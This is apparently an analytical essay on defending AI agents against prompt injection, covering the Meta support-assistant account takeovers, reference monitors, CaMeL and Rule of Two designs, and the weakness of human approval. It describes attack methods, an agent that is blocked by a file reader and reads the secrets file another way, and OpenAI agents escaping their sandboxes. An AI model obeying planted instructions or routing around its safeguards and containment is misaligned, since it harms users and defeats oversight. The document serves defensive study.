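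Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code shows that confidence in a safeguard can lead to greater autonomy, since classifiers now approve actions that users used to approve. It is weaker evidence for the fourth premise as a whole, because Anthropic had commissioned outside tests that gave it some basis for its confidence. Researchers could test the premise directly by giving two groups of administrators the same agent and filter, then telling one group that the filter blocks 95% of known attacks and the other how it performed against attackers who adapt. If the first group set higher spending limits, the description would be the cause. Comparing companies' permission settings before and after they bought a filter would be easier, but the results would be harder to interpret, because companies that plan to give an agent more power have a good reason to buy a filter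 first.

### Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts using Meta's AI support assistant. In December 2025, Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) had announced a test of the assistant, along with "simpler verification" for people locked out of their accounts. In March, Meta (2026) began rolling out the assistant on Facebook and Instagram wherever its Meta AI chatbot was available. The assistant could carry out some requests itself, including password resets, at first only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow.

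Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attack from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town. He requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code that let him set a new password. In another video, described in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the attacker's request begins "Just link my new email address". According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026), TechCrunch verified that a mailbox an attacker controlled had received a code.

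The hacked accounts included the Obama White House's dormant account and that of the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) cites a filing with Maine's attorney general, according to which Meta had notified at least 20,225 people and the attacks had begun around 17 April. That is an average of about 450 accounts a day until Meta discovered the problem on 31 May. The true number may be lower because Meta's count may include owners who had reset their own passwords, as SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* explains. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a New York Times report that the flaw affected about 34,000 accounts and that attackers compromised roughly 20,000 of them.

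In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta insists that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug in separate code, which meant that the system did not check whether the email address belonged to the account. If Meta is right, the control that failed was ordinary software outside the model, although many people took the incident as proof that a chatbot can be talked into anything. Meta has an interest in blaming a bug, since it is expanding its use of AI support. But a false statement to a state's chief law officer would be risky, and the planned repair, checking the address before any reset, fits the explanation.

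The letter doesn't mention any training or instruction that should have made the assistant suspicious, so the case provides little evidence about how well model-level safeguards resist attack. Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers were talking to the assistant directly and didn't need hidden text. He advised against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step.

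The first premise was true for some Instagram users and false for others. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the user's phone. Meta reports that an attacker with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also said their method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication. But Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays claims by security researchers that protected accounts were also taken over. Meta and the hackers have little reason to coordinate their stories, so their version is more likely. Meta's figures can't confirm it, because the company counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

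Taking an account required little determination and only one successful attempt. Meta reversed some of the loss by cancelling the fraudulent reset links and making the affected users prove their identity again. If anyone read the users' private messages, Meta could not undo that. 404 Media reports that victims complained they had no way to reach a human, so even a reversible loss could last for some time.

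The evidence for a false sense of safety is mixed. In December Meta had told users that new account hacks were down by more than 30% in a year and that its systems recognised their usual devices and locations "better than ever". These attackers apparently needed only a VPN to get past the location check. But in the same announcement Meta encouraged users to turn on two-factor authentication, the precaution that seems to have worked. No report shows that anyone left it off because of the assistant. It was also Meta, not its users, that gave the assistant power over their accounts, apparently while relying on an address check that was not working.

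Meta's mistaken confidence in that check fits the fourth premise better than anything its users believed. Still, "theatre" is an odd word for a bug. A smoke alarm with a flat battery makes a family feel safer than it is, but most people would call it broken. The family needs to test the alarm and replace the battery, not stop trusting smoke alarms. The location check is closer to theatre, because it seems to have worked as designed, Meta advertised it to users, and an attacker could satisfy it easily. It may still stop attackers who don't know about it, so it was probably worth having.

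Meta may also have reassured users too early. A spokesman said on 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) relays reports from the following day that more users had lost their accounts and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Meta's letter dates the tool's removal to 31 May, which contradicts the hackers' claim, but the users reporting lost accounts could have been late to notice earlier thefts.

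### A filter sold with its failure rate

Suppose a vendor sells a prompt-injection filter and states plainly on the first page of the contract that, in tests, an attacker who saw the agent's replies and had 100 attempts got past the filter in 20% of scenarios. The vendor also warns there that no one should use the filter as the only protection for an agent that can spend money or send private data.

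This filter falls far short of Willison's standard. But a company that reads the notice, installs the filter and keeps its payment limit at $50 has bought a modest improvement in security. This isn't theatre, because the company feels only as safe as the evidence allows. If the company instead ignores the notice and lets the agent run the payroll, it is being reckless, but the vendor hasn't deceived it.

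The same filter can be security theatre for the company's customers even though the finance director understands it. Suppose the company tells customers that "advanced AI security" protects their data but doesn't mention the 20% failure rate. Customers then upload tax returns they would have withheld had they known. Whether the filter is theatre depends on what each person has been led to believe, so a notice that reaches only the buyer can't prevent it for everyone.

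Meta's recovery process is therefore closer to theatre than this filter is as its buyer uses it, although a broken check explains most of the harm. The filter would be an even clearer case if its notice were replaced with the claim "blocks 95% of attacks", based on a list of old injections. It would stop as many attacks as before, but a buyer who believed that claim would have a reason to raise the payment limit to $5,000.

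## Controls outside the model and where they fall short

A company that caps its agent's payments at $50 limits its losses without having to know how easily someone can fool the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026, since revised) proposes basing an agent's security on controls of this kind. Under its proposal, developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a downloaded program. The rest of the system should then stay secure whatever the model tries to do with its tools.

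### The boundary where an agent acts

A model's output does no damage until something acts on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore places security at the "action boundary", the set of interfaces through which an agent opens files, runs commands, contacts other computers or saves information for later. A security policy lists the actions and information flows permitted there. The user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand what it permits.

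A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against the policy before it runs. If a planted paragraph tricks the email assistant into trying to forward the inbox to a stranger, the monitor blocks the action. By the paper's definition, no security violation has occurred, even though the attacker completely fooled the model. The same check applies if the assistant misunderstood its user.

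The monitor, the policy and the operating system beneath them belong to the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly for the security to hold. Engineers try to keep this base small because a bug anywhere in it can undo the protection.

### Five principles applied to the email assistant

The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security. They are easiest to understand in the case of the email assistant.

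Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. This assistant has to read today's messages and forward some of them to one address, so its account shouldn't let it delete mail, open last year's messages or write to anyone else. With those limits, an attacker who takes control of the assistant gains very little.

Complete mediation means that every request goes through the reference monitor, but developers can easily overlook a route. For example, the mail software might check forwarded messages and miss calendar invitations, which can also carry text to an outsider.

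Tamper resistance protects the monitor and the policy from the agent. If the list of approved recipients is in a file that the assistant can edit, a planted instruction can make it add the attacker's address and then forward the mail. Amp, a programming agent from Sourcegraph, had a similar flaw. It could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run automatically.

Information-flow control restricts what an agent does with information it obtained legitimately. Suppose the assistant may read a message about salaries and may also write to suppliers. A monitor that checks each action separately would let it send the salaries to a supplier. Information-flow control attaches a label to the salary message, copies the label to anything the assistant derives from it, and blocks the letter because the supplier may not receive information with that label.

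The paper's fifth principle, "human weak link", is that designers should expect people to make mistakes. A user may approve a message without reading it, an administrator may write too broad a rule, and a programmer may leave a bug in the monitor. If Meta's account of the Instagram thefts is right, the missing check on email addresses was such a bug.

### Eleven attacks on real agents

The paper then examines eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real agents and records which principles each one broke.

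| Principle | Attacks that broke it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's descriptions of two attacks list more violations, which would raise the counts to seven for least privilege, four for complete mediation and three for tamper resistance.

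One of the attacks targeted Claude Code in 2025. Instructions the attacker hid in a code file led the agent to read a file of secret keys and send them out in a network lookup. Claude Code required the developer's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it mistakenly let one common diagnostic command run without it. The attack violated least privilege, because the agent could run shell commands more freely than its task required, and secure information flow, because secret keys reached an unknown computer.

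The paper finds that all eleven attacks violate secure information flow, partly because it defines the principle broadly. In one attack on Devin, another programming agent, it counts accepting instructions from an unknown origin as a violation. On that reading, every successful prompt injection violates the principle. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote an earlier report on the same eleven, and most of the attacks steal data.

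The analysis was also done with hindsight. Nobody rebuilt the eleven products according to the principles and attacked them again, so the paper gives a plausible diagnosis without measuring how much protection the principles provide. It says the suitable defence against several of the attacks is still an open research problem.

### Removing one of three abilities

The simplest designs limit how many abilities an agent has at once. In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Noma Security found this combination in many MCP servers. Willison's example is an email asking an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them. An assistant that lacks any one of the three abilities can't complete the theft. Removing the ability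 to send data out usually inconveniences users least.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent with no way to send anything out can still delete a calendar or corrupt a database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such damage. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy input;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
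- [C] it changes the state of a system or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. To remove A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. To remove B, it works in a test environment with no real data. To remove C, it sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. The first option leaves most of the inbox unread, and an attacker who breaks into a friend's account can still reach the assistant. The second is no use for answering real mail. Most users would therefore have to choose the third.

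An agent can also change its combination of properties partway through a task. For example, it could research a question on the open web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens the company's records. It couldn't leak the records, but text it had read on the web could still make its answer wrong. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address these lesser harms.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things. Meta also changed its diagram's label for that combination from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it leaves the developer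 to decide which systems matter. A developer who forgets to count the calendar can follow the rule and still leave the calendar open to attack.

### A plan made before the agent reads anything

Another approach is to let an agent keep all three abilities but prevent untrusted text from choosing its actions. In Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, a privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model writes its plan before anyone opens the mail. For the email assistant, a simplified plan might look like this:

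```
for message in read_inbox("today"):
    if quarantined_model("Is this operational?", message) == "yes":
        forward(message, to=CHIEF_OF_STAFF)
```

Ordinary software carries out the plan. A planted paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, which can't do anything except answer the question. The attacker may get his own email classed as operational and forwarded to the chief of staff, but he can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

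Some plans depend on details that must come from untrusted text. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the budget to the address that Bob gave in his last message. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who inserts a message into the conversation could supply his own. The software would then send the budget to the attacker while following the plan exactly.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this problem by adding information-flow control. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works:

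1. The privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter attaches labels to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies it.

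In the budget example, the policy might require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the budget. The thief's address isn't on that list, so the interpreter blocks the message, no matter how convincing the email was.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, and completed a comparable share of ordinary tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or limiting the set of tools, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". That loss of utility should shrink as models get better at writing programs.

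AgentDojo probably underestimates the loss of usefulness, though. CaMeL fixes its plan at the start, so a task can fail if something unexpected happens, such as a missing software package. Xiang and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy as it goes. A design that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points. The same design could fail half of a programmer's tasks if that many involve surprises.

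Xiang and colleagues also criticise the benchmark for using fixed attacks. This matters less for CaMeL than for a trained filter, because CaMeL's policy check doesn't depend on how the attacker words the email. It matters more for designs that let an agent revise its plan, such as Progent, which passes unrestricted text from the environment to a second model that updates the policy. An attacker can aim text at that second model, so developers who relax the fixed plan to recover usefulness may lose some of its protection.

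### Controls in use in 2026

Companies have begun to offer several of these controls. OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry stolen data. OpenAI states that injections can still reach ChatGPT and affect its answers, so the mode removes only one of the trifecta's three parts. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approved of the mode because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk and that using it means losing some functionality.

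In September 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published guidance for companies that run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that the guidance calls "default-deny" for tool calls the most critical pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, a policy engine evaluates each tool call and refuses any that no rule permits. If someone connects a calendar to the email assistant, the assistant can't use it until an administrator writes a rule allowing it. Without default-deny, the assistant could use the calendar immediately, and the administrator would have to anticipate every misuse.

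The guidance also recommends that:

- software limit each search to records the user may see, and filter the results before the model receives them;
- actions with a high impact go to a person, however confident the system is;
- backups be in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach;
- software automatically suspend an agent that crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

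Backups that the agent can't delete make some otherwise permanent losses reversible, even if an attacker controls the agent. AWS's *Agentic security* also recommends giving each agent its own identity and temporary, narrowly scoped credentials. A stolen credential that expires once the agent has handled the morning's email is much less useful to an attacker than one that works all year.

AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because its AgentCore service, according to its documentation, checks each tool call against default-deny rules outside the agent's reasoning. But the guidance also names Open Policy Agent, which is not an AWS product, and the principle is much older than AgentCore. The advice is based on experience, and Help Net Security's report gives no measurements of how many attacks default-deny has stopped.

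Many users don't have such controls switched on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but only if the user turns this on. OpenClaw's documentation says the container "is not a perfect security boundary", though it limits the damage when the model does something foolish. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox is also optional. People who keep the default settings therefore depend more on the model than the list of available controls suggests.

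### Rules for tasks stated in ordinary language

A reference monitor can enforce only the policy it has. A phone app does roughly the same things every day, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but writing a policy for an agent is difficult because its user may ask for something new every few minutes.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment saying the work is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the policy should change, because the agent no longer needs to write anything. But the agent has already read text from the page, and if a model uses everything the agent has seen to write the new policy, an attacker's text can influence the rules. Clearing the agent's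 memory first would be secure, but the agent would lose whatever it had learned.

Researchers have built systems in which a language model translates the user's request into formal rules. Ordinary software then enforces the rules reliably, but most of these systems don't check whether the translation is correct. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a correct translation as one where the rules permit the same actions as the request in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. If a user says "tidy up my inbox", no test can establish whether the rules should let the assistant delete a newsletter.

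The software must also enforce the policy at a level where actions have a recognisable meaning. A browser agent works by clicking and typing, and no sensible rule forbids clicking at a particular point on the screen. A design called ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, where posting a comment looks different from changing a password. This works best when a website's developers explain what its requests mean.

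A policy rule that is too broad allows actions an attacker can exploit, while one that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. Default-deny makes overly narrow rules more common. These are safer at first, but people who are repeatedly blocked tend to widen them. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered general-purpose tools such as Python, which can do almost anything.

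### Labels that spread

Information-flow control has a difficulty of its own when data passes through a language model. If a model reads several documents and writes a paragraph, no reliable method can show which documents influenced which words. The cautious solution is to assume that all of them influenced everything. If Rᵢ is the set of people who may read document i, then the set who may read the paragraph is

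R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Each additional document can shrink R but never enlarge it. Suppose only the sender, the user and the chief of staff may read each message in the inbox, except for a letter from the user's doctor, which only the doctor and the user may read. If the assistant summarises the whole inbox, the only permitted reader is the user. The software then refuses to send the summary to the chief of staff, even if it doesn't mention the letter. Researchers call this label explosion, because eventually every piece of data carries every restriction and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

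CaMeL reduces the problem by tracking the values in a program separately instead of as one long text, so a summary of ten work messages need not carry the doctor's restriction. But if the quarantined model has to read the letter and the work messages together, its answer carries all their labels.

Systems with labels usually allow exceptions. Declassification releases particular sensitive information, and endorsement lets the system trust particular outside data for a stated purpose. Someone has to authorise each exception, which is hard to do safely. A digital signature on a tool's documentation could help by proving who wrote it, but wouldn't prove that the instructions are harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests research into measuring how much each document affected an answer, for example by removing the document and seeing whether the agent's actions change. Until such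 methods are reliable, designers have to choose between blocking some harmless messages and asking somebody to approve them.

### People who approve without reading

Most of these designs rely on human approval for the hard cases. The Rule of Two requires supervision of an agent with all three properties, and the SANS and AWS guidance sends high-impact actions to a person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that human approval can be a very weak check.

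Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Using both would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

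Developers at work may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted everything. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because they were just as low at the beginning.

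Figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts were probably harmless, so even a careful reader might approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval as a whole. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. A system that asks a person about a few important decisions should therefore get better answers than one that interrupts them 100 times a day. For example, if the email assistant asks before every forward, its user will soon stop looking at the addresses.

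Willison accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The classifier is also a model-level safeguard, so replacing people with it brings back the original problem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

A control can work as designed and still allow a theft. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can by default contact only the websites on a list. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed that files could still leak, because the list included Anthropic's own file storage service and the rule didn't restrict whose account the agent could use there. A planted instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account.

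Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Although these emails went to nobody else, opening one could leak private data through images loaded from outside websites, as in the ForcedLeak attack on Salesforce.

Google's programming tool Antigravity shows a different failure, in which a rule covers one route and the agent finds another. The tool's file reader would not open certain files, including one that held secret keys. When planted text asked for those keys, the model tried the file reader, was blocked, and used a general-purpose command to display the file instead. This was a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. The model's capability made the failure worse, since a less capable model might have given up when the file reader blocked it.

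Developers can close such gaps once somebody reports them, such as by restricting uploads to the user's own account. But some attacks need only the actions that the job requires. The email assistant's plan lets it forward operational messages to the chief of staff, so an attacker can write a false notice about a supplier's new bank details and let the assistant forward it. The notice arrives from a trusted colleague's mailbox, which may make it more convincing. No rule about recipients would stop this, and a rule against forwarding messages about payments would also block genuine ones.

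### Containment failure at OpenAI

An agent may also defeat its containment without any attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the objection that capable models will find weaknesses in whatever confines them, citing a September 2026 post by the cryptographer Matthew Green. The main evidence for this view is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while some of their model-level safeguards were off. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, but they got past the isolation and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

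The paper argues that the incident doesn't discredit containment, because OpenAI had applied the principles incompletely. Some outgoing requests escaped the restrictions, which violated complete mediation. Agents in supposedly isolated runs could communicate, which violated secure information flow. They also got broader network access than their tasks required, which violated least privilege.

This diagnosis is specific enough to be useful, since each gap suggests a repair. But it is a weak defence of containment in general, because after any breach someone can find a request that the monitor should have checked and conclude that mediation was incomplete. If OpenAI, with its expertise, left such gaps around agents it knew to be capable, an ordinary company will probably leave some too. The paper concedes that complete containment is difficult to build and test, especially when it depends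 on large services designed for many purposes.

Its better argument is that fixed rules make security gains easier to keep. If an administrator narrows the set of permitted actions and the software enforces the new policy correctly, everything that was forbidden before remains forbidden. Retraining a model can undo earlier gains. Opus 5.5, for example, follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models did.

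## The case for imperfect safeguards as one layer among several

Controls outside the model have bugs and gaps, and some attacks use only actions that those controls allow. The companies that sell agents therefore combine these controls with trained models and classifiers, and they don't claim that any one of them is enough. In their view, a safeguard that lets some attacks through is still worth having if another layer limits the damage. How strong this argument is depends on what the other layer is and whether it tends to fail at the same time as the model.

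### OpenAI's cycle of attack and retraining

In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Fortune reports that several security researchers soon showed a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the agent. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explained how the company itself searches for such attacks.

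OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its Atlas agent. The attacker proposes a text, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the text several times before settling on a final version. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

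OpenAI hopes that its computing power and its access to the agent's hidden reasoning will help it find attacks before outsiders do. These are advantages, but an outsider needs only one attack that the search missed. OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after the retraining, so its account shows that the cycle finds and fixes attacks, but not how many remain.

The company doesn't expect to eliminate prompt injection. It compares the problem to scams, which nobody has eliminated either, and aims to make attacks steadily more expensive. The Decoder calls this comparison misleading, and the two problems do differ. Text that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others, whereas a lie that fools one person may fail on the next. But this uniformity also helps the defender, because one update can correct every copy of the agent, which is impossible with all the people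 who might fall for a scam.

### What still holds when the model is fooled

OpenAI says that most known attempts to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail because the model refuses. For the rest it relies on a check called Safe Url. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A crawler records addresses that are public on the web. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
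2. When the agent is about to load an address, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before anything opens.

A web address with a user's stolen data added to the end is very unlikely to be in the index, because the crawler never saw that data. This is true even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

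The check is meant only to stop data from leaking unnoticed through an address. It examines one address at a time, so a series of visits to public pages might still spell out a secret, as Ayush Paul managed to do through Claude's choice of links. It also does nothing about the resignation letter, which needs no link. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as sending an email. But if the agent decides when to ask, an attacker who has fooled it may also have persuaded it not to. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that very broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to mislead an agent, even though the agent is supposed to check before sensitive actions.

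Two of OpenAI's options don't depend on the agent's judgement. In Atlas's logged-out mode, the agent can't send mail from an account it isn't signed in to. In Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the agent browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. Both modes prevent the agent from doing some of the things people want it to do.

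Microsoft (2025) states the principle more clearly than OpenAI does. It separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Microsoft uses both, but aims to design its products so that a successful injection does not harm customers. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email but the user has to send it, so an injection can do no more than produce a bad draft. Administrators can also label sensitive files to keep Copilot from using them.

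Microsoft's guarantees cover only the routes that somebody has thought of. After Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through the address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route and looked for similar ones. A later product, Copilot Cowork, could still leak data through images. Microsoft also warns of covert channels, in which an attacker learns one bit of information by observing whether the agent called a tool, and nobody can list all of these in advance.

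Google's design for Chrome makes more use of a second model. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a planning model that reads web pages and proposes actions, and a "user alignment critic" that can veto them. The critic, also built with Gemini, sees the user's goal and a description of the proposed action, but not the web page. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, and a customer review on the shop's page contains an instruction to open the user's webmail. The planner may follow the instruction, but the critic can veto the action simply because opening webmail is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. The critic would be less likely to block a purchase if the review steered the agent to a shirt costing twice as much, because the user did ask for a shirt.

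Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. The browser enforces the limit, but a variant of the critic decides which sites are relevant, so a model error can still widen the limit. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Google first shipped a simpler version with only the second list.

Other parts of the design don't depend on a model. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks. It restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, and it never gives the model direct access to saved passwords. However, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" before making a purchase or sending a message. A user who wants to be sure that nobody can buy anything in their name would need a more reliable safeguard.

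Anthropic seems to depend more heavily on models. If an attack gets past both Claude and the classifiers that guard it, the remaining protection is the ordinary software in each product, such as Claude Cowork's list of permitted websites.

### Crude attacks and expensive ones

An imperfect safeguard is most useful against low-effort attacks that have no specific target. Most of the injections that Google found on the open web were crude. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some pages contained instructions for AI assistants to collect credentials and send them to an email address. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the PIGuard filter reduced the success rate of a stock attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. If 1,000 agents faced such an attack, the filter would protect about 300 that would otherwise have been compromised.

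A filter that catches 99% of attacks would prevent 99 of every 100 thefts from people who stumble on malicious web pages. Willison considers even such a filter "effectively worthless", but each prevented theft matters to the person who would have been robbed.

Two other objections are stronger. First, the filter would not have protected anyone using a model such as GPT-5 Mini, which already resisted the stock attack. Second, the attacks may not stay crude. Google expects them to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and criminals have begun to automate their work. A company therefore needs to know what a filter adds to the model it uses now. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with each new defence switched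 on and then off. It doesn't give the results, but any company could run the same comparison on its own agent.

Safeguards can also make targeted attacks more expensive. With PIGuard in place, the automated search by Nasr and colleagues typically needed about 3.5 times as many queries to beat Gemini, though the cost was still very low. Schulhoff argues that guardrails don't deter attackers at all, but a thief who wants money has to make a profit. In simple terms,

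profit = v × G − C,

where C is the cost of finding a text that works, v is the number of victims it works on before the developer blocks it, and G is the gain from each victim. Suppose training has raised C to $2,000, a payment limit holds G to $50, and monitoring allows the developer to block the text after 20 victims. The thief then takes $1,000 and loses $1,000 overall.

With these invented figures, all three protections are necessary. The thief would make $98,000 if the payment limit were $5,000, $900 if a working text cost only $100 to find, and $3,000 if the developer responded only after 100 victims. The safeguard in the model only has to cost him more than the other two protections let him earn, so it doesn't have to be strong enough to stop him by itself.

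This calculation assumes that the attacker wants money and pays his own costs. A spy who wants one official's email, or a former employee with a grudge, may spend $2,000 on an attack that earns nothing. Schulhoff's view of deterrence is probably right for such attackers, and the company has to rely on limiting what they can reach.

### Time to notice and respond

An attacker who fails 50 times before succeeding gives the defender 50 chances to notice the attack. Microsoft sends alerts from its injection classifier, Prompt Shields, to the system where security teams watch for other attacks, so an analyst can connect a suspicious email with, for example, an odd login an hour later. These alerts are more useful when attackers need more attempts, because 1,000 rejected attempts from one account are much easier to spot than a dozen.

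A fixed rule is often the quickest remedy for a known attack. According to Gavish, Google can reconfigure a central policy engine to block a particular text pattern or combination of tools. Meanwhile, Google generates variants of the attack and retrains its classifiers on them. The rule may be crude and easy to evade, but it only has to work until the retrained classifiers are ready.

The signals have limits too. A classifier raises an alarm only for attacks it recognises, so the best attacks are the least likely to trigger one. Attackers may also practise on a model running on their own computers, where no provider can observe them. Real attacks can also get lost among false alarms, because people soon stop reading alerts that are almost all false. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter catches 90% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail. For every 10,000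 emails, the security team would receive about 100 false alarms and, most of the time, one real alarm.

Xiang and colleagues ask whether an agent that has spotted malicious instructions in a document should keep using the rest of it, a question that training alone doesn't answer. In many settings it probably shouldn't, because whoever planted the instructions may also have changed the figures. A model that silently ignores the instructions and completes its summary has resisted the injection, but its user never learns that the document is suspect. It would be safer for the model to report what it found, so that the user or other software can decide what to do with the source.

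### Decisions that no fixed rule covers

Some decisions depend on what a text means, and programmers can't reduce those to a rule. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a payment rule from the CaMeL design, which requires the recipient's details to come from the user. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment even though the user requested it, because the account number is in the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a particular shop, the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker could have planted a false price of $900. The rule would still allow that payment, because the recipient is Joe. A model might notice that the price is unusually high for a bouquet.

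Xiang and colleagues' other example is an agent that fetches sales figures from a billing service. When the service replies that the old address no longer exists, the agent finds a new one in the documentation. A program can check that the new address is correctly formed but can't easily determine whether it leads to the same invoices or to somebody else's server.

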